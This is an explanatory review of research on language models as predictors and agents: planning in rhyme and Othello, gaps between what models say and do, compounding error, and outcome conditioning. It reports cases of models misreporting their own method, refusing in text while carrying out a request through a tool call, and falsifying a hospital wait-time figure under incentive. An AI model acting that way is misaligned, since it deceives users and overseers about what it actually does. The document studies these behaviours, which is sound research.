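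Results were weaker for couplets. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before the rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words had. The models wrote most of the line with little regard to its ending, then used the first line to find the sound they needed near the end. The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they tested different things. Maar and colleagues' fill-in test can detect any above-chance leaning towards a rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the changed words led up to the new rhyme better than the original ones.

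### Planning, or rules that resemble it?

Looking back for a sound at the right moment is a useful rule. Sceptics hold that language models contain many such rules, each tied to a local pattern, and that together these rules can look like planning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists "a loose collection of heuristics" as one thing a language model might be. It adds that any version of this hypothesis must allow for mechanisms at least as complex as induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it.

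Some evidence supports the sceptics. The Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a memorised table of last digits. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its explanation imitated human explanations and did not match the method it had used. Maar and colleagues also cite Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that a system which spends a constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues answer that people's general capacity for planning is also limited, yet they still plan ahead when they speak, and that a rhyme requires only modest planning.

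For the board games, the two views are more compatible than they sound. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, or chains of simple tests, to describe what single units in Othello-GPT respond to. The network appears to update its internal board first and then work out legal moves from it, and the second stage could consist entirely of small rules. The experiments that altered the internal board rule out a network whose rules link moves directly to moves without representing the board. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) argues that such findings still don't explain how the network comes to encode the board, and that the recovered model applies only to the game it was trained on.

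Neither good output nor a successful probe shows whether a model is planning or following a set of rules. Hanna and Ameisen showed this for probes with stories in which a model had to introduce an animal in the next sentence. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced the model's activity at that point with activity from a story that led to a different animal. The second animal appeared less than 10% of the time, so the probe had found a correlation that the model mostly didn't use.

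More informative experiments change what the network represents or test it outside its training data. If a model is planning, changing the represented goal should change the steps before it, and the new steps should make the new goal easier to reach. If it is following local rules, the last step may change while the earlier ones stay the same or change in ways that don't help reach the new goal. Unfamiliar situations also test the network's model of the world. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from 10 million games, includes games of uniformly random legal moves, where habits learned from human play help little in tracking the pieces.

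By these standards, the evidence for internal models of a game is strong, and the evidence for planning in text is good over a word or two and mixed over a line of verse. Most of the models that gave the mixed result are small for late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size. They describe the ability as piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for separate tasks. None of these experiments tested whether models plan over a whole task, or whether a planner inside a predictor could take control of the predictor.

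Hanna and Ameisen suggest why imitation might teach planning slowly. A model that fails to foresee "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability incurs a small loss on that token. The training document then supplies the correct "an", after which "accountant" is easy to predict, so the model never has to finish a sentence it has begun badly. Reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan, because the model has to continue from its own output.

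## Does imitating what people say bring with it what they do?

The Effective Altruism Forum user doubted that training a model to imitate what people say would teach it to imitate what they do. Researchers can now test this because models have tools and leave detailed records of using them. They usually note what a model says it values, believes or would do, then see what it does when it has a choice.

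People are the natural standard of comparison, and their actions don't match their words very consistently. Across many studies, the correlation between intending to do something specific and doing it is about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Broad personality traits predict particular acts less well, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. A perfect imitator of people would therefore reproduce much of this inconsistency. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared people with ten models and found that, for both, the values they declared on a questionnaire agreed only modestly with the choices they made in scenarios. A gap between what a model says and what it does is therefore evidence against the transfer from speech to action only if it is larger than the human gap or different in kind.

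### Self-descriptions and track records

In the broadest comparison, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 existing agent runs from public benchmarks and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. They labelled what the agent did at each step and measured its choice of words. They kept only the features that were stable within a task, carried over between tasks and distinguished one model from another. The remaining 79 features formed six traits. A "planful" model, for example, writes what it will do next at almost every step.

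Four of the traits have an obvious counterpart in the Big Five, a standard personality questionnaire, which the models also answered. The largest correlation between a trait and its self-reported counterpart was 0.20, in the opposite direction to the one expected. Models that described themselves as agreeable used slightly fewer cooperative words such as "we" and "please". The largest correlation in the expected direction was 0.12, between planful behaviour and self-reported conscientiousness. With at most 80 models, these estimates are imprecise, so a true value near the human 0.3 remains possible for planfulness and conscientiousness, but not for the agreeableness pair. Four of the six traits are also measured from wording alone, so some of what counts as behaviour here is only what the models say.

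Models' answers to more specific questions predict their behaviour a little better. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically handle everyday situations, such as a request whose constraints can't all be met. The behaviour a model named most often was also its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

These results are weak evidence about imitation, though, because a model describing its own habits has no particular person in the training text to imitate. A better test is to ask the model to imitate a specific person.

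### Imitating a particular person

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, gave each model a long description of a person, with hundreds of details, and then an everyday errand to which one or more of those details was relevant but not mentioned. In one scenario, the person is vegan and needs to order a meal. The researchers tested this scenario with a survey, a chat with an assistant who kept suggesting animal products, a restaurant website and a desktop ordering app. In the last two, a program checked what the model ordered.

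The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did everything the description required on 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 50.5%. A description can therefore control what a model buys, even when no one tells the model to act on it.

Passing one version of a scenario only partly predicted passing the others. Of the 140 scenarios that existed in all four versions, GPT-6 Astra passed 80% to 89% in each version but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 85.7% in the survey version but only 37.9% in all four. Some of this inconsistency is chance, since repeated runs of two other models on the same task gave the same result only 74% to 92% of the time. Astra was still somewhat consistent across versions, since it would have passed only about 52% of the scenarios in all four if its results had been unrelated.

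Models also didn't consistently fail more often when acting than when speaking. On tasks about food, the median model passed 81% of surveys, 73% of app tasks, 68% of website tasks and only 49% of chats, where another speaker was pushing it to change its mind. On the 34 tasks about attitudes to risk, the median model did better in the app (82%) than in the survey (75%). Huang and colleagues illustrate these attitudes with a cautious investor, who should avoid highly leveraged assets when rebalancing a portfolio.

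Some app failures probably happened because a model failed to click in the right place, but that can't explain all of them. When the person was sceptical of social media and had a new device to set up, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every step correctly but chose photo-sharing and public feed apps.

### Acting against a stated judgment

A model may take a wrong action because it can't identify the action as wrong, or it may say the action is wrong and take it anyway. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 248 scenarios to separate these cases. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. She can report 38, change entries to get 29, or ask for an extension. The model is asked in one conversation what Dana should do, and in a separate one it takes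 Dana's role and must choose. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, answered that Dana should report the true figure, but in her role it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

In 19% of the scenarios where pressure had some effect on OLMo-3, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong. Without the incentive, the figure was 10%. This difference is barely distinguishable from zero, but a finer measure, the probability the model gave to the wrong option, shows a clearer effect of about 5 percentage points. Part of the overall gap between judgement and action comes from the set-up, because the model could reason before judging but had to act at once with a single letter. The actions were choices from a menu, so the experiment tests what a model does in the agent's role, rather than what it does with tools.

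Researchers can test whether models act on their refusals by checking their tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that all six models it tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out with a tool call in the same interaction. Stronger safety instructions made this rarer but didn't stop it. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models went ahead with up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. It would be strange for a person to refuse a request while carrying it out, so this looks different in kind from ordinary human inconsistency.

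Conciliatory words can be equally uninformative. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, although it had nothing to apologise for, and then continued to defect even when the opponent cooperated.

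### Belief and action in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the gap between belief and action inside a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved around a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being and whether it had the key. They also worked backwards from its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is

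R = maxₐ E[v(a)] − E[v(a*)],

where v(a) is the estimated value of the position that move a leads to, a* is the move the model made, and E averages over the positions the probes consider possible. A gap of zero means that no other move was better, given the estimated beliefs and values.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. Better information about the grid doesn't explain the improvement, because the probes located the model less accurately after reasoning than before. The estimates are uncertain because, on positions held out from fitting, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap before reasoning may come from errors in the inferred values. In three examples that don't depend on those values,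 the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

The researchers then altered the model's written reasoning, with much clearer results. When they pasted the reasoning from one decision into the prompt for another, the model gave the move from the pasted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in that position 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the choice every time if the model had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. Adding a neutral sentence switched the choice 9.6% of the time.

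Edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push did. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with activity from another decision worked at most 20.8% of the time. These edits may have targeted the wrong place, so their weak effect doesn't show that the model ignores the information in its internal activity. The text edits show that what a model has just written can strongly affect what it does next. In other studies, a model's words predict its actions poorly partly because it produced those words in a different context.

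### Why speech and action come apart

One possible cause of the gap between what models say and what they do is that text records far more talk than action. If that were the main cause, models built on the same base model should have similar gaps, and training on records of action should narrow them. None of these studies measured how much of the training text records action, so the explanation is largely untested. Reblitz-Richardson compared two assistants built from the same Llama-3.1 base model. Under pressure, Meta's version leaned an extra 2.8 percentage points towards the option it judged wrong, while Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, showed no detectable effect. The balance of talk and action in the base model's training text can't explain that difference, because both assistants share that text.

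Post-training can create a gap between what a model says and what it does if it shapes the two unequally. That would explain why the gap can differ between two versions of one base model, and it implies that a model trained to refuse in words may still make the tool call. Tulu 3 already showed no gap after its first stage of post-training, which suggests that the difference between versions arises early. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) proposes a similar cause for the gap it found, that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match the description. Training a model's words can also change its actions, but not reliably. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on written refusals alone. In three cases, the models also made fewer harmful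 tool calls and went on making harmless ones. Other models stopped making some harmless calls too, or produced garbled output.

A third possibility is that a model responds differently to a questionnaire and a task because they resemble different kinds of documents. If so, its behaviour should match its self-description better when that description is still in its context. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this on 11 models by asking about a specific intention and then observing the behaviour. Within one conversation, the average correlation on three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. In separate conversations, only two models kept a clearly positive correlation. The correlation fell most for giving in to social pressure, from 0.47 to about zero. For honesty about confidence it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so some links between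 speech and action don't depend on the model seeing its earlier answer. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more stable across conversations but didn't restore the correlation with behaviour.

Different contexts may not fully explain the gap between what models say and what they do, because it persists when researchers make the same internal change to a model in both settings. In *Representational Control over Self-Report &amp; Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added directions to the internal activity of four open models while they answered questionnaires or played two gambling games. Directions derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the gambling in none. Directions derived from the model's own choices in a game changed the gambling in all 16 tests,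 with little effect on the answers. By combining the two kinds, the researchers could usually make a model report more caution while it took more risk, or the reverse. At least for risk-taking in these small models, describing a bold person and making bold choices rely on largely separate representations.

Finally, a model may lack the skill to turn what it knows into the right action. In that case the gap should appear even when the task gives the model no incentive to misbehave, and should shrink as models become more capable or have time to think. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly predict an opponent's next move in a game but then fail to adapt their own. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures the problem by having a model calculate a score for each of several options with unknown payouts and then choose one. In a similar test in *PaperGuide* (2026), the small model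 Qwen2.5-7B chose the best option in only 41.6% of the cases where its calculation had correctly identified that option.

Reasoning before acting helps a great deal with some failures of this kind. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that always required a tool. It counted how often a model recognised the need but failed to make the right call, and subtracted how often it made the right call without recognising the need. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for a standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for a version that reasons first. But a bad result alone doesn't show that a model failed to act on what it knew. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage stock, therefore compares each agent with an ideal decision-maker that has the same information. It also records separately whether the agent noticed a change in demand and whether it ordered accordingly.

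The evidence on reasoning is less consistent where values are involved. When Reblitz-Richardson had models think about what was at stake before acting, rather than restate the situation at similar length, the probability of the wrong option was 35 percentage points lower in Meta's Llama and 8 points lower in OLMo-3. But in another set of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, where following an approval rule would let a third party come to harm, thinking first made models less likely to break the rule to protect that person. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), three of the four models gave advice that matched their stated values slightly less well after reasoning. The "action" in that study was written advice, so it compares two kinds of speech.

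The gaps between what models say and what they do probably have different causes. Lack of skill best explains failures to use a tool or follow a calculation, since reasoning nearly eliminates some of them. For gaps in values and refusals, unequal post-training and the change of context are the best-supported causes. The shortage of recorded actions in training text may contribute to all of these gaps, but testing this would require training models on text with different proportions of talk and recorded actions.

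### Learning from records of action

A model's fluent talk about honesty, caution or veganism is weak evidence of how it will act. But a model can still learn to imitate actions, because many actions leave records that it can learn from directly. WebGPT learned its browser commands from such records, without first having to describe itself as a good researcher.

Learning from actions has limits too. In the gambling experiments, directions derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they captured something closer to a habit in one game than a general taste for risk. Training may generalise more widely than such directions do. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking. That transfer went from actions to speech, while the question here is about transfer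 from speech to actions.

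## Why can an accurate predictor of experts act badly?

A model can predict an expert's recorded actions very accurately and still do badly when a program carries out its predictions. Small mistakes can lead it into situations the expert never met, where its predictions are less reliable. The expert may also have acted on information that the record leaves out. More accurate prediction means fewer mistakes, but even a perfect predictor would lack that information.

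### How one mistake leads to others

A model that learns to steer by imitating a good driver learns only from situations that driver encountered, which rarely include being partly off the road. When the model steers, a small error can put the car on the verge, where no demonstration shows what to do. The next prediction is then more likely to be wrong, taking the car further from the situations in the training data. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how quickly this compounding error can grow.

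Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator makes a different choice from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If J stands for the expected total cost, then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

At each of the T steps, the imitator has at most about an ε chance of leaving the expert's path for the first time. After that, it may act wrongly at every remaining step, adding a loss of 1 each time for at most T steps. Multiplying T, ε and T gives the bound, εT².

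If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step and can never get back on track, it will spend an average of 4.9 steps off track in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. Doubling the task's length almost quadruples that number. The bound allows up to 10 and 40 such steps. An agent with the same error rate that corrected each mistake immediately would average only 0.1 and 0.2 bad steps.

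*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better bound for an imitator that has learned to cope with its own mistakes. Over T steps, the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations it gets into, and u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

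Their training method, DAgger, aims for few errors in those situations. It first trains the imitator on the expert's runs. The imitator then acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the data, retrains the imitator and repeats. For the agent that repaired `price.py`, a programmer would review the agent's wrong turns and write down the right next command after each one. Ordinary training text contains some similar corrections, since programmers' records include mistakes and repairs, but the mistakes are the programmers' rather than the model's.

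### When the quadratic growth disappears

The T²ε bound treats the error rate per step, ε, as fixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how it changes as tasks get longer in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. A longer demonstration contains more of the expert's choices, so a network that uses the same parameters at every step can learn more from each demonstration. If ε falls in proportion to 1/T, then T²ε grows only in proportion to T.

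Foster and colleagues proved that training with log loss can achieve this, because it fits the probabilities of whole runs. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, they showed that with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and R is the most that a run can cost in total. The length of the task appears only through R. Suppose there are enough demonstrations to bring the chance of ever leaving the expert's path down to 1%. The expected extra cost is then at most 1 in a task of 100 steps and 2 in a task of 200, even if the imitator never recovers.

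The result appears to suit language models well, because they train on log loss and use the same parameters for every token. But people don't always write the same thing in the same situation, and when an expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length. The proof also relies on the strong assumption that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly.

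The experiments reflect this second condition. The imitator's shortfall did not noticeably grow with task length for a simulated walker or an Atari game, but it did when the task was to close a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the strings get longer.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth in error in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do. In theory, then, compounding error can be severe, but plain imitation can sometimes avoid it. Experiments are needed to find out how severe it is for a particular agent.

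### Acting without the expert's information

Foster and colleagues assume in their proof that the imitator sees everything that determines the expert's choices. Many records omit some of this information. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, perhaps from private data. Rises and falls are equally likely. The trader buys before a rise and sells before a fall, so every trade makes a profit.

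Suppose a model trains on records that contain a trader's trades and profits but not the private data behind them. It correctly learns that the trader buys half the time and always profits after buying, so P(profit | buy) = 1. If a program then carries out the model's predictions, it buys half the time, whatever the share is about to do, and only half of its purchases make a profit. In the usual notation, P(profit | do(buy)) = 1/2, where "do" means that someone imposes the action instead of observing it.

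Let θ stand for the direction the share is about to take. The two probabilities are

P(profit | buy) = Σ_θ P(profit | θ, buy) P(θ | buy) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1,

P(profit | do(buy)) = Σ_θ P(profit | θ, buy) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Observing the trader buy is evidence that the share will rise, because the trader knew which way it would move, but the model's own purchase is no evidence, because the share's direction had no influence on it. A model that has only learned to predict the records uses the first formula in both cases, so it predicts that a profit is certain. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of error an auto-suggestive delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not correct it, because the model's predictions about the trader are already correct.

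The greater danger comes after the purchase, when the model makes later choices as if the profit were certain. The purchase itself is less dangerous, because an uninformed trader can't do better than chance when choosing between buying and selling.

Ortega and colleagues show how this problem develops over many steps, using five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which machine is best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by six (0.6/0.1), and the loss divides them by three (0.25/0.75). The odds therefore double after a losing play, and the imitator's probability that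 machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. If it counts only the loss as evidence, the probability falls to about 8%.

In one simulation, an imitator that made this error played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times. Two of the three imitators that made the error settled mostly on a wrong machine, while all three that treated their choices as interventions came to play mostly the best one.

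Something similar can happen when a model writes. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. People who named an author in the training text had usually seen the name, so a name in that text is good evidence of authorship. Once "Maxwell" is in the context, the model may treat its own guess as equally good evidence and go on to describe Maxwell's other work. This would explain why models sometimes persist with facts they have invented.

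### Mistakes as evidence about the writer

A model can also treat its own mistakes as evidence of how competent the writer is. Karvonen's chess network, for example, played worse after random opening moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in language models doing simple sums.

The researchers gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. They then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

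The model became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as errors were added. The researchers suggest this may be because a model trained to produce the most likely continuation drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". If so, errors compound more severely in these models than is usually assumed, because each mistake makes another more likely even when the next step is no harder.

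### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested whether a model could lose an auto-suggestive delusion by training on its own attempts. In their padlock game, the player flips one switch at a time until 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change at random. The researchers generated games played by experts who knew the whole code, and trained a small network to predict those games. The network could learn the ten fixed digits from them, but not the other five.

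The experts never got the code wrong, so a network trained only on their behaviour will predict that the lock will open once it has flipped the last few switches, even though it had no information about the code when it flipped them. The researchers compared its probability that the lock would open with the true probability, using a measure that is zero when the two agree. The score was 1.386, the same as for assigning 100% probability to something that has a one in four chance of happening.

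They then had the network play, labelled its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on the results. The delusion measure fell to 0.177, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining had corrected the network's false belief but had not given it the missing digits of the code. A player who sets the ten fixed switches and then flips each of the other five once tries six of the 32 possible combinations, which would open about 19% of locks. Both results are close to that figure. To do much better, the network would have had to try more combinations or find out the code. A network trained only on random play opened 0.05% of locks, so nearly all of the skill came from imitating the experts.

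Retraining works because the network's choices in its own games are independent of the hidden digits, so the fraction of attempts that open the lock is a fair estimate of P(open | do(flips)). Similarly, if a model bought shares at random, its records would soon show that only half the purchases made a profit. The model doesn't need the hidden information, but someone has to let it act and report the results.

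Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which an expert who knows the hidden information labels the model's own runs. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes less useful as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert, while this remedy is still needed because the delusion remains however good the predictions are. They point out that recorded demonstrations alone are generally not enough to remove the delusion.

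### How far do these failures limit current agents?

One pessimistic argument, which Sinha and colleagues associate with a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, assumes that each step carries a separate risk of failure and that the agent can never correct a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, the agent completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of success falls to about half after 69 steps.

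But the same formula gives 693 steps at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Agents can also correct some mistakes, though the argument assumes they can't. How much these failures matter therefore depends largely on whether agents notice their mistakes and can fix them.

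**Feedback from tools.** In the `price.py` example, the wrapper supplied the test's output. If the model had written `1 passed` itself, it would have made its later predictions as if the repair had worked. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion has little effect when observations reveal the hidden facts, and for many programming tasks a test reveals the most important hidden fact.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that whether agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on the kind of feedback they get. The study classified 6,967 mistakes made by agents on long tasks. Agents recovered from a first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected it. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed the errors. Agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse tended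 to notice that something was wrong but remained stuck, because they got less useful feedback. The mistakes that started a failure were mostly errors of reasoning and planning, so they need not have come from drift or delusion.

Smaller models are worse at recovering from their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B on two sets of tasks that require many tool calls. The model made at least one error in 79% of the runs on one set and 96% on the other, and later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps.

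Without outside feedback, a model may not correct a mistake it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with the same errors either as their own output or as somebody else's. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in somebody else's, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that this figure comes from 14 open models that don't reason before answering, and proposes having the model review its work in a fresh session.

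Auto-suggestive delusion would predict such a blind spot, since the model would take its own text as evidence. *Self-Correction Bench* favours another explanation, that the training data contained too few examples of writers correcting themselves. Forcing the model to write a word signalling a correction shrank the blind spot by 89%. Unlike the network in the padlock game, these models already had the knowledge to correct their errors, so prompting them to reconsider often worked.

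A longer context lets an agent keep more of what it has observed, but also more of its own mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, showing a model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy. This worked because the model needed only the latest total to continue. An agent repairing a large program can't safely discard everything it read an hour ago, so it would need to remove its errors selectively.

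The Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not get worse as the number of errors in the history increased, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text, or that earlier turns may have influenced them less because the software removed their old reasoning from the context. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

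*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to train a small coding model on runs that included its own actions, with a larger model as the expert. At each turn, either the small model or the expert acted, but the small model always learned from the action the expert chose. The small model acted more often as training went on. After this training, it solved 27.3% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 22.9% after plain imitation of the expert and 11.2% before either kind of training.

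They also measured how much the small model's predictions differed from the expert's in the situations the small model reached. With plain imitation, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence that compounding error affects language-model agents and that training on their own runs reduces it.

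Even so, the DAgger-trained model failed on almost three quarters of the problems. It submitted an answer to nearly all of them, and in 64% of the failed submissions the main fault was a wrong solution, rather than code that wouldn't run or an edit to the wrong file. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a variant in which the small model starts a task and the expert takes over partway through, so that the training data includes recoveries from the small model's mistakes.

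The evidence on auto-suggestive delusion in today's agents is much less direct. Douglas and colleagues used small networks and simple games, and named full-scale language models as a next step. Their theory suggests that the delusion should be weakest where agents have trained on the real results of their own actions and can check the facts they depend on. Programming agents often meet both conditions, but customer-service agents may meet neither. If a customer-service agent invents a refund policy and the customer thanks it, nothing in the conversation shows that the policy doesn't exist, and the agent may rely on the policy in its next reply.

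## Can predicting consequences be turned into choosing actions?

Two of the routes on Christiano's list take into account whether an action will work, which pure imitation does not. In outcome conditioning, the model is given a result and fills in the action that came before it. In the outer loop, a program compares the model's forecasts for different actions.

One model can be used both to predict consequences and to choose actions, because both tasks use conditional probabilities from what Zhu describes as one joint distribution over actions and observations. But even if the model had learned this distribution perfectly, a program would make different choices depending on which of these probabilities it used.

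### Filling in the action

Christiano's sample prompt for outcome conditioning was "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm ____". If X is a traveller's arrival in Oxford, the model might fill the blank with "she caught the fast train".

Let s stand for the situation, a for an action, and R for the event that the desired result follows. Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) P(R | s, a),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The second factor favours actions that work. The first favours actions that people often take, and it affects the answer however much the user cares about the result.

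Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and it succeeds 20% of the time, while they choose B 10% of the time and it succeeds 90% of the time. Then 18% of all attempts are successes with A and 9% are successes with B, so a model conditioned on success picks A two times in three. Its success rate is 43%, which is better than the 27% that people achieve but far below the 90% from always choosing B.

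The best-known version of the method uses numbers instead of a sentence. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network of the same design as GPT on records of games and simulated robots. Before each situation and action, the record contains the return-to-go, which is the total reward collected from that step to the end. The network learns to predict each action from the recent returns-to-go, situations and actions. To use it, a developer enters a high target return. The program carries out the predicted action, reduces the target by any reward received, and runs the network again to predict the next action. The idea appeared earlier in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), which observes that any run, good or bad, is a correct example of how to get the return it got.

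This can produce better behaviour than any of the recorded examples. Chen and colleagues trained the network only on random walks through a small set of connected points, with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal. When they asked for the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths. On simulated walking tasks, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for plain imitation of the same records and 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a leading reinforcement learning method that learns from fixed records. In the Atari game Qbert, however, the Decision Transformer scored 15 and Conservative Q-Learning scored 104.

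Chen and colleagues also tried plain imitation of only the highest-scoring runs. When data was plentiful, this often did about as well as the Decision Transformer, which suggests that much of the Decision Transformer's advantage came from choosing which runs to imitate.

### Luck and skill

A good result can follow a bad action by luck, and outcome conditioning then gives the action credit. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which the recorded players choose each of three actions a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble also pays 1 half the time, but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The other gamble also loses money on average, and never pays exactly 1.

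Among the runs that scored 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the first gamble. A model that imitates these runs scores an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the target was 1. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a third of the runs that scored 1 would still be ones that took the gamble and got lucky.

The problem disappears when chance plays no part, since a sequence of actions that worked once will work again. Paster and colleagues note that the standard tests for these methods, including Atari games, mostly involve little or no chance, which had hidden the weakness. They fix it by sorting the records into groups that don't depend on how the chance events turned out, then conditioning on a group's average return instead of the return of a single run. This earned the full 1.0 in their gambling game, where the Decision Transformer's best average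 was −0.02, and raised the score in the number puzzle 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81, where 1 is the maximum.

Luck does less damage when the target is a simple success or failure that matches what the user wants. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact conditioning on such a target never lowers the success rate. For a single choice, the proportional gain is

(new rate − old rate) / old rate = Var(Q) / (mean of Q)²,

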